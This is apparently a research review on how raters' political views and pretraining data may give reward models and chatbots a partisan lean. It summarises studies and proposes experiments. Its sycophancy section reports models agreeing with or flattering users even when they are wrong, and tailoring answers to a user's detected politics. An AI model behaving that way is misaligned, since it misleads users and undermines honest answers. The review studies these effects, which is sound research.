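Questions with a clear political slant may be a small part of a preference dataset, but their influence can reach further. A reward model has to score answers it has never encountered, so it learns general features that predict what raters choose. The truth of a claim about rent control gives little help with a claim about policing. A left-leaning or right-leaning way of arguing may appear in both answers, and if it predicted raters' choices on one topic, the reward model may favor it on the other. (Reward models can also exaggerate features that are easy to detect, such as length.)

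In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested how broadly a political reward shifts a model's positions. They built a reward from separately scored qualities of an answer, then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. They trained three models to imitate the highest-reward answer to each prompt. All three moved toward conservative positions, even on political topics absent from the training data.

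Gaebler and colleagues set that political reward by hand. In another experiment, on gender bias, they put the bias into the labels instead. They took preferences between job recommendations and flipped some toward the stereotype, for instance toward an occupation held mostly by women when the person was a woman. Ordinary reward models learned the bias, and the language models trained with them recommended stereotypical jobs and movies more often, although the altered labels concerned only jobs. Together the experiments make it likely that political bias in labels would spread too, but neither used truthfulness labels from partisan raters.

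Fine-tuning, where a model learns directly from example answers without a reward model, produces a similar spread. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on topics such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The examples were defensible as fact, so a fact-checker might not have removed them. However, the shift was smaller when the examples used a chatbot's usual conversational tone, and 200 uniformly slanted answers are much more one-sided than ordinary preference data.

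Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason for the spread in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. They identified some artificial neurons that affect a model's stance on a single political topic and others that affect its stance on many. Training that changes the shared neurons would also shift the model's stance on topics the training didn't cover.

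### When the rater also wrote the prompt

In the cases discussed so far, the raters' politics favored one party. The effect is different when people rate answers to their own prompts, as when ChatGPT shows a user two answers side by side, an interface Lambert describes. Because the rater is also the user, an answer that suits the rater's politics also agrees with the user.

If the wording of the prompt reveals the user's political side, the reward model can learn to favor answers that agree with the user, whether the user is on the left or the right. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users even when they are wrong.

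In the numerical example, every rater now shares the user's politics, whatever the make-up of the panel. Raters prefer truths that favor the user's side in 88% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 2.02, and truths that favor the other side in 64%, which gives a gap of 0.58. For the hard claims, the gap for truths that favor the other side is −0.33, much worse than the −0.07 from the 80/20 panel. Having equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning raters would not change these figures.

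Shapira and colleagues' author-coupling conjecture is that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because raters favor answers that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested it. They also note that raters may cause sycophancy by choosing an agreeable answer because it seems kinder to the user, even when they think the user is mistaken.

The rule can affect behavior only if models detect which side a user is on, and they often do. *Framing the Narrative* by Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with questions on contested political topics. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative moved its answers toward the user's side. Politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants", also reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for models with downloadable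 weights and 4.2% for closed models. The study's design can't show whether preference data caused this behavior.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models either a user's opinion or a description of the user's political type. A model's sensitivity to one did not reliably predict its sensitivity to the other. A test that uses only stated opinions could therefore miss models that adapt to the user's identity.

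### Do preference data reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence that raters prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers. When the team optimized answers with the reward model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

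A good answer should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The figures in the table below are differences in percentage points, and a positive figure means that raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one.

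| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +9.8 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +7.8 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | +1.1 | −2.3 |

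The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it occurs where the user is right. But the preference is large in Chatbot Arena when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Users of that site vote on answers in their own conversations, so the result fits the author-coupling conjecture. Other differences between the datasets could explain it too, such as their prompts, the models they compare and their instructions to raters. The categories also don't separate political claims from others.

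Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models at successive stages of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But in all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. The earlier training data also included text from larger models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences could have had an indirect influence that Yang and colleagues couldn't measure.

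Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people talk with an AI assistant about three contested policies, including a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. Some participants used a version told to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test with factual questions, this version kept to correct answers under pressure better than the ordinary assistant, with 81.9% accuracy against 59.6%. Participants still rated it less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. Versions told to be more agreeable were rated no better than the ordinary assistant, which already agreed with users often. People seem to have penalized disagreement more than they rewarded extra flattery, and training on such ratings would teach the model to disagree less.

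## Do liberal and conservative raters judge AI answers differently?

The political shift in the calculations above comes from experiments on headlines. A few research teams have asked people with known politics to judge AI answers directly. The teams found some differences between liberals and conservatives, but none asked the raters whether the answers were true.

### Ratings of answers about gender

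Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026). Each person rated five AI answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The qualities were toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias; truthfulness was not included. Helpfulness covered only clarity, completeness and relevance, so a rater who followed the definitions could give a false answer full marks.

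The answers came from a small open model that the team picked partly because it has no safety filters. When asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", the model produced an answer that treated the premise as true and gave their upbringing as the cause. People who rate commercial chatbots probably see far fewer answers like that.

Ali and colleagues estimated the effect of politics while holding country, gender, age and ethnicity constant. The extended version of the paper (2025) gives the results as odds ratios:

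| Quality | Odds ratio, conservatives compared with liberals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and openness | 1.28 | 0.006 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 0.010 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity | 0.94 | 0.50 |

An odds ratio of 1.28 means that a conservative's odds of giving a higher rating were 1.28 times a liberal's. If a liberal had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was sensitive, a similar conservative would have about a 56% chance. Ali and colleagues write that conservatives found the answers 27.9% more sensitive, but that figure is the increase in the odds, so their wording makes the difference sound bigger than it is.

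Both political differences could be due to chance. The five regressions contain 70 coefficients for traits such as country, age and politics, and three or four would have a p-value below 0.05 even if none of the traits mattered. Neither political difference would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

The lack of effects on the other qualities is also uncertain, partly because the sample had 587 liberals but only 208 conservatives. The published figures for stereotypical bias imply a 95% interval from about 0.87 to 1.24, which is consistent with an effect nearly as large as the one on sensitivity. The results therefore don't show that politics affects only ratings of sensitivity.

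The regressions also test only whether conservatives give higher ratings overall. Contamination, as defined earlier, depends on whether raters favor answers that suit their own side. The team's data might allow a test of that for these five qualities. To get varied answers, they told the model to respond to some prompts as a Republican voter, some as a believer in patriarchy, and some with a focus on equality. Their regressions allowed for average differences in ratings between these instructions but didn't estimate whether the gap between liberal and conservative raters changed with the instruction.

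### Training a model on one side's ratings

Ali and colleagues also trained two copies of each of seven open models, which had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. One copy learned from liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and the other from an equal number of conservatives' ratings. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then marked each copy's answers as emotionally aware or not.

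On average across the seven models, the copies trained on liberal ratings scored about five percentage points higher (0.049, p = 0.010). The two sets of copies did not differ clearly in toxicity.

DPO learns from which answer was rated higher, so a rater who raises every rating by the same amount doesn't affect the result. This is why a model trained on conservatives' ratings can score lower on emotional awareness even though conservatives gave higher ratings for it. The five-point gap could reflect a real difference in how the groups ranked the answers, or noisier ratings from one group. When rating toxicity, liberals agreed with one another slightly more than conservatives did (0.39 against 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as liberals do.

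Whatever the cause, the experiment is direct evidence that the politics of a rater panel can change how a model behaves. Each panel was entirely one-sided, so a mixed panel with a moderate lean would presumably change it less.

The extended version also reports each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as math, science and history. The copy trained on liberal ratings scored higher for four of the models and the copy trained on conservative ratings for three, with an average gap of about 0.1 percentage points. Ali and colleagues warn that MMLU has little to do with what they trained the models on.

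A test like this could miss political contamination even in models trained on truthfulness labels. Suppose raters like those in the worked example choose between a truth that favors one side and a falsehood that favors the other, and each side is right equally often. An all-liberal panel and an all-conservative panel would each pick the truth 76% of the time, but they would err on different claims. A useful test would have to report accuracy separately for truths that favor the left and those that favor the right.

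### Slant is not the same as falsehood

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran a much larger study of how Americans see AI answers about politics, described in the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They collected answers on 30 political topics from 24 models and removed the models' names. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs and judge their partisan slant, gathering 180,126 judgments.

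Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant in most models, but Republicans thought it was stronger, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). Republicans perceived the slant in the models of all eight companies studied, and Democrats in those of seven. Participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

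These judgments measure perceived slant, not truthfulness, and a rater can find an answer slanted without thinking that any of it is false. For example, when asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and participants judged it left-leaning. A conservative could fairly object to that choice of arguments, even though the answer made almost no factual claims that could be checked.

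An accurate answer may also seem slanted when the facts favor one side. Hall told Harrison that people might even see a plain statement of facts as biased. The study wasn't designed to test this. Its topics mostly involve conflicts between values, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't believe participants were mistaking objective facts for slant.

The team also asked participants to rate the quality of the answers, which is closer to what preference data record. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that, for models released by late summer 2025, Republicans gave Republican-slanted answers higher quality ratings than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. However, all three groups gave much higher ratings to answers without a slant.

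If annotators behave the same way, they will often prefer an even-handed answer to a partisan one, whichever party they support. Their party would matter most when both answers are slanted. The preference for neutral answers may be somewhat exaggerated, though. If the same people judged slant and quality, those who disliked an answer for another reason may have been quicker to call it slanted.

Raters who prefer neutral answers don't necessarily prefer accurate ones. Hall recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Training on ratings that reward balance could encourage this kind of hedging on questions with a clear answer.

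People also seem to prefer AI systems that share their politics for fact-checking. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) offered participants a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Most moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning one, so shared politics doesn't fully explain the choices. Choosing a chatbot also differs from grading its answers, since annotators usually can't tell which model wrote the text.

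### Does politics matter more when a label is more subjective?

The ratings by Ali and colleagues suggest that politics may affect labels more when they depend more on personal judgment. If so, it should affect truthfulness labels relatively little, because whether a claim is true is a more factual question than whether it is sensitive. Two studies of social media posts allow a rough test, since each asked the same raters for several kinds of label.

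For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 American crowd workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. The "speculation" label, which meant unverified claims spread for political advantage, is fairly close to a judgment about truth, although Wang and colleagues stress that their labels differ from fact-checkers' verdicts.

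Cramér's V measures the link between raters' ideology and each label, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.27 for speculation but only 0.06 for conspiracy. At first sight, this supports the idea that ideology matters more for labels that leave more room for opinion, as speculation seems to.

Centrists used the speculation label most, and the trend from liberal to conservative was very weak (a correlation of about −0.07), so the 0.27 association doesn't mainly reflect a split between left and right. Only six of the 34 workers called themselves conservative, and only three were Republicans. The average worker labeled about 88 posts, but the test treated roughly 3,000 labels as if each came from a different person. A few centrists who defined speculation broadly could have produced much of the association.

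*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (Stanley, Datta and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and better balanced panel of 201 Americans to label 2,000 YouTube comments, most of them about COVID-19 vaccination. One Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labeled each comment, recording whose experience it described (the "subject"), whether that person was vaccinated, and whether the comment expressed regret about the vaccine.

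Political affiliation influenced the subject label (p < 0.001), which records whose vaccination it was, but had no detectable effect on the labels for vaccination status and regret. Stanley and colleagues call the subject label subjective and vaccination status more factual, so those two results again seem to fit the idea that politics affects subjective labels more. The regret result fits less well, because deciding whether a writer regrets a vaccination surely takes at least as much interpretation as identifying the subject.

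Agreement between raters is another rough measure of how subjective a label is. The table uses kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two studies calculated kappa differently, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

| Posts | Label | Agreement (kappa) | Influence of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Conspiracy | 0.43 | Very weak (V = 0.06) |
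| Election | Hate speech | 0.32 | Weak (V = 0.17) |
| Election | Speculation | 0.21 | Stronger (V = 0.27) |
| Election | Satire | 0.16 | No notable difference between parties |
| Vaccine | Subject | 0.51 | Detectable |
| Vaccine | Regret | 0.45 | Not detectable |
| Vaccine | Vaccinated | 0.43 | Not detectable |

The first three election labels follow the expected order, with more political influence where raters agree less. Satire does not fit this pattern, but workers used that label so rarely that a difference would be hard to detect. In the vaccine study, politics affected the label on which raters agreed most, but the effect was tiny. If the test included all 6,000 labels, the reported statistic corresponds to a V of about 0.04, which is smaller than the V for the conspiracy label in the election posts.

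Raters' politics also seem to matter little in harm ratings, even though few rating tasks are more subjective. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to use their own values to rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Liberal raters gave lower harm ratings on average, but politics and the other rater traits in the model, such as education and experience of online abuse, together explained only about 2% of the variation. Adding combinations of traits to the model raised this to about 7%, while the content of the requests explained 27%.

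Headline experiments pose the opposite problem, because political agreement raises accuracy ratings even though whether a headline is true is a factual question. The crowd-worker study with 302 Americans fits the idea better, since it found no clear leniency toward workers' own party and no significant effect of workers' politics on their errors overall (F = 1.43, p = 0.232). But Soprano lists both tests as exploratory rather than preregistered, so they deserve less weight.

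The headline experiments may find a larger effect because they compare how each rater judges claims that favor their own side with how they judge claims that favor the other. The two studies of social media posts mostly compare how often each political group uses a label overall. If Democrats and Republicans both go easy on their own side, they can use a label equally often while applying it to different posts.

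In the vaccine study, Republicans, Democrats and Independents didn't differ significantly in how often they marked comments as regretful. But Democrats and Independents agreed on individual comments more than Republicans and Independents did (kappa of 0.50 versus 0.37). Republicans may therefore have read some comments differently, which wouldn't show up in the overall totals.

These studies give little reason to think that truthfulness labels are protected from raters' politics just because they concern facts. Whether politics affects a label may depend more on whether the text clearly favors one side. For example, whether crime rose under a particular president is a factual question but also a highly political one, unlike a question about the boiling point of water.

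### The study that is missing

No published study appears to have connected raters' politics, their judgments of whether AI answers are true, and the truthfulness of a model trained on those judgments. Ali and colleagues recorded raters' politics and trained models but didn't ask raters whether answers were true. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall recorded politics and used AI answers but asked about slant and quality. Participants in the headline experiments judged whether claims were true, but the claims didn't come from a chatbot and nobody trained a model on the judgments.

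Existing preference data are hard to use for comparing liberal and conservative raters, because standard records leave out which rater made each choice. A developer that recorded this would still have to ask raters about their politics, and outsiders could check the result only if the developer released both the rater records and the answers about politics.

Developers publish tests of political bias, but these examine the finished model. Hall notes in *AI's Political Architecture* that recent studies by Anthropic and OpenAI each used the company's own models to grade the answers. Such tests may show that a model leans left or right, but they can't show whether raters caused the lean.

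Small panels also make political differences hard to measure. If a fifth of the roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors had been conservatives, any comparison would have depended on those eight people, and one unusually strict or generous rater could have changed the result. The election-post study has the same weakness. Separating political differences from personal ones would take hundreds of raters.

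A direct test could combine the existing designs. Researchers would collect true and false AI answers that favor each side, and a separate group would check which side each answer favors. Equal numbers of liberals and conservatives would then judge the answers' accuracy. The researchers would train one copy of a model on the liberals' labels and another on the conservatives', and measure how often each copy makes false claims that help the left or the right on topics absent from the training data. The ratings need not cost much, since Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 participants about $6,000 in total. Establishing which answers are true would probably take more time and money.

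## Does the political lean of reward models come from raters?

Researchers can measure a reward model's political lean without knowing anything about its raters, by having it score statements from both sides. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic. In an example from the MIT News article *Study*, the left-leaning position on paid family leave is that the law should require it, and the right-leaning position is that employers should decide.

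The team tested three public reward models trained on preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest in the largest model, but the models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

The lean of UltraRM, the largest model and the one with the widest gap, cannot be attributed to left-leaning human raters alone. UltraRM learned from 749,702 comparisons, and according to *UltraFeedback* (2023), 340,025 of them (45%) came from an AI system's ratings, though that system may have absorbed human preferences during its own training.

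### Reward models trained only on facts

Preference data mix truth with helpfulness and tone. To isolate truth, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets:

| Dataset | Content |
|---|---|
| FEVER | Claims about people, places and other subjects, based on Wikipedia |
| SciQ | Science questions with right and wrong answers |
| TruthfulQA | Questions designed to elicit false answers from language models |
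| Generated facts | 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini |

One of the true statements is that the British Museum is in London, and one of the false ones is that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. The team trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on each dataset five times with different random splits. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the resulting reward models scored left-leaning political statements higher on average than right-leaning ones.

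These 12 results are not fully independent, because all the models were pretrained on the same text and given the same political test. A quirk in either could have affected every result.

Hidden political content in the factual datasets could have explained the lean, so the team searched for political keywords and read the matches. These made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. Most were neutral, though one science question gave "human actions" as the main cause of recent global warming. The team removed the political items before training, and the models still leaned left in 11 of 12 cases.

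Wording could also explain the lean. If false statements contained "not" more often than true ones, and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model might score right-leaning statements lower because of that word. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the generated facts, it leaned the same way as the reward models, so wording probably explains much of the lean there. On the other three datasets, the classifier's lean had no clear relation to that of the reward models. At least eight of the nine combinations involving those datasets leaned left, so the left lean doesn't depend on the generated facts. However, a classifier limited to three-word sequences can't detect broader features such as an optimistic tone.

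The people who built the factual datasets were not a partisan panel judging political answers, so a reward model can acquire a political lean without any political bias in its labels. The politics of the raters who produce preference data could still add to a lean that has other causes.

### Topics where the lean reversed

The lean differed by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated how a statement's political side affected its reward overall, plus an adjustment for each topic. The table shows the sum of the two. A negative figure means that left-leaning statements scored higher than right-leaning ones. The two columns use different reward scales, so the sizes of the figures can't be compared across columns.

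| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Health care | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxes | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The models trained on facts leaned right on the death penalty and very slightly right on taxes. The models trained on preferences leaned left on nearly everything except taxes, where the small positive figure could easily be due to chance.

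If the raters had simply preferred Democratic positions, the scores should have leaned left on taxes too, since the parties have long disagreed about taxes. The raters could still have influenced the scores if many of them were liberal on the environment but conservative on taxes. We can't tell without records of their views.

The models leaned much further left on labor unions than on climate change, which also casts doubt on the idea that they lean left because the facts support left-wing claims. Climate change is the topic on which scientific evidence most clearly supports claims associated with the left, so if training on facts caused the lean, we might expect it to be largest there. The statements about labor unions mostly express values, which scientific evidence can't settle.

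*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues instead that successful alignment training necessarily produces a left lean. If so, even Republican raters would help create that lean by faithfully following a developer's instructions. But "inevitable" is too strong. On 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Graham and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans', by 0.047 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Further training on right-leaning answers about economics reduced the difference to about zero.

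### What a reward model inherits

Reward models usually start as language models that have already been trained on large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. If that text leans left, the reward model may lean left before it is trained on any ratings.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used AI models to classify samples from four pretraining datasets. Each dataset had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was highest in The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. The classifiers missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

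Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the training text with the models' own positions on eight policy issues. The correlation averaged 0.88 across all pairs of models and datasets. For Pythia, the model family that Fulay and colleagues used, it was 0.66, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so the link is uncertain there. The version of Pythia that Ceron and colleagues tested even leaned slightly toward restricting migration. These correlations also don't establish that changing the training text would change a model's positions.

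An experiment can show this more directly by changing the base model while keeping the preference data the same. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) first examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

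Llama-based reward models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was moderate (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same pattern before any preference training.

They then trained their own reward models from both base models, using the same comparisons and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. When they added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, even 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with the other two.

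The generated facts in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues make up only 2,000 true–false pairs, so training on them probably left much of what Pythia learned in pretraining unchanged. Pretraining is therefore a plausible source of the political lean.

However, Christian and colleagues did not measure party preferences. Their closest test used words linked to moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists generally find that liberals put more weight on care and fairness, and conservatives on authority, loyalty and sanctity, so neither set of models fits one political side. The study is good evidence that reward models inherit values, but only indirect evidence that they inherit a party lean.

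### Why base models can look neutral

If pretraining causes the lean, "base" models, which have had no further training, might be expected to show it. Several studies found that they lean less than finished chatbots, or not at all. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), three base models were near the political center, while the chat versions of the same models gave answers close to those of strong Democrats. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that base models, like chatbots, made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, but their lean was generally milder.

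Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a similar pattern in attitudes toward countries. They gave seven pairs of base and chat models short accounts of international incidents and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were close to neutral. After post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot, six of the seven models had shifted in the direction associated with the developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from nearly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor.

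That was by far the biggest shift toward China, and the model was the only one that ended up clearly favoring the country. Six of the seven shifts went in the same direction, but that could also be luck (p = 0.125). A test that took the size of the shifts into account gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032).

Despite their paper's title, Bladon and Bent did not vary who rated the answers. Post-training also includes example answers for the model to imitate, ratings by AI systems and the developer's own rules, any of which could have shifted the models' politics. Ceron and colleagues studied Olmo 3, an open model whose training data are public. They found 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one among its example answers, and 4.46 in its preference data. A model that imitates the example answers can pick up their lean before any rater has compared two answers.

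Even examples without political content may be enough to shift a model's political lean. Graham and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on left-leaning material about music shifted its survey answers on gun policy and economic inequality. Left-leaning training on economics also shifted answers on these topics, among others.

A neutral result can also be misleading, because a base model may have learned political associations and still score near the center on average. Base models are trained to continue text, and many answer survey questions inconsistently. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, their answers mixed liberal and conservative positions almost evenly. Bladon and Bent accept that their base models might have had preferences the test didn't reveal.

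Language models can represent party differences internally. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a Llama chat model as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The classifier scored 0.935 at separating Republicans' tweets from Democrats', on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If the features that distinguish the parties overlap with those that distinguish true from false statements, training on one could affect the other. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who did not take part in the study by Fulay and colleagues, similarly suggested to MIT News that language models learn tangled representations, so training for one task can bring out an unrelated bias. If so, the associations come from pretraining but affect scores only after later training. That would explain how base models can be neutral while reward models lean left,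 though nobody has yet shown it happening in Pythia.

### Does the lean depend on the test?

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all the political statements that Fulay and colleagues used, and it may not have represented both sides equally well. It was told to write left-leaning and right-leaning statements of similar style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says clean energy will create jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one says subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that favors optimistic answers would score the first higher regardless of its politics. If many pairs differ this way, part of the measured lean is a preference for an optimistic tone.

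The team checked that the statements belonged to the intended side. Another small language model, Gemma-2B, gave the left-leaning statements an average 81% chance of being liberal but the right-leaning ones only a 65% chance of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements used language more typical of the left. For example, a defense of school choice included the phrase "values and preferences" to describe what parents want. A check of 300 pairs with GPT-3.5 found nearly all the statements on the correct side. Neither check can show whether a conservative would recognize the right-leaning statements as good versions of their own views.

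Surveys avoid this problem because people wrote and answered the questions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used 493 Pew questions to compare seven public reward models with 60 groups of Americans. For each question, Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how closely these matched each group's answers.

The reward models best matched people from the South with less formal education. They were also a relatively good match for people who identified with neither main party, and a relatively poor match for people with more extreme ideologies. One would expect a different pattern from a strongly left-leaning model, yet UltraRM was among the models in both studies.

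The two results can both be right because they measure different things. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two opposed statements a reward model scores higher. Elle compared whole sets of answers to questions on topics including politics, science and personal relationships. When a reward model gives several answers similar scores, the resulting percentages are nearly equal, so they resemble those of any group whose members disagree with one another. That could make a model look close to moderates even if it slightly prefers the left-leaning answer each time.

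Elle also found that the seven models ranked the political parties in a similar order of closeness (an average rank correlation of 0.83). Since the models learned from different data, a shared cause such as similar pretraining seems more likely than seven rater panels that happened to have the same politics. But there were only four party categories, including independents and "something else", and the method could have made the rankings similar. Elle didn't vary the raters or record their politics, so the study can't show where the models' opinions came from.

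### Raters from different countries

One small experiment did vary the raters, though by country rather than party. Researchers at Stanford used comparisons from PRISM, a public dataset that records where its raters live. They trained four copies of a small Qwen model, one each on ratings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. For each copy they used about 600 pairs of answers, all from conversations in which raters could choose any topic and were not steered toward values or controversy.

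The researchers then used questions from international surveys to test whether each copy's opinions resembled those of its raters' country. In the table below, own-country advantage is a copy's similarity to opinion in its raters' country minus its average similarity to opinion in the other three countries. Similarity runs from 0 to 1.

| Raters' country | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
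| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

None of these figures differed reliably from zero. All four copies were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that the base model mattered more than the raters. The American and British copies differed slightly in style, with the American one using more colons and the British one more question marks. But a classifier distinguished their answers with only 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

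This result is weak evidence about the effect of raters' party, because people from one country disagree widely about politics and the conversations gave raters few occasions to favor a political side. Six hundred comparisons is also far fewer than the roughly 100,000 that Christian and colleagues needed to offset differences between base models. The experiment makes it less likely that a small set of ratings on neutral topics carries national opinions into a model, but a large set of ratings on political answers could still carry partisan ones. Ali and colleagues did find that models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed in emotional awareness.

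### An experiment to separate the causes

Each of these studies leaves at least one possible cause uncontrolled:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What it shows about raters' party |
|---|---|---|
| Fulay and colleagues | Training data and model size | A lean can arise without partisan raters |
| Christian and colleagues | Base model, with the same preference data | Reward models inherit values, but party was not measured |
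| Elle | Which public reward model to test | Nothing direct, since raters' politics are unknown |
| Country experiment | Raters' country | Very little |

The test proposed earlier, with one model trained on each side's labels, could be adapted to isolate the effect of party on a reward model's lean. The Democratic and Republican panels would have to judge the same pairs of answers, and both reward models would have to start from the same base. The panels should match in age, education, religion and region, because American Democrats and Republicans differ in all of these. (Matching answers the question of whether party matters by itself. A developer who wants to know what would happen after recruiting more Republicans should compare ordinary samples of each party instead.)

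Both reward models would then score the same political statements, ideally written by people who hold the views. Let $L_D$ be the lean of the model trained on Democrats' choices, and $L_R$ the lean of the one trained on Republicans' choices. Each is the average score of left-leaning statements minus that of right-leaning ones, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Then:

$$\text{shared lean} = \frac{L_D + L_R}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{party effect} = \frac{L_D - L_R}{2}$$

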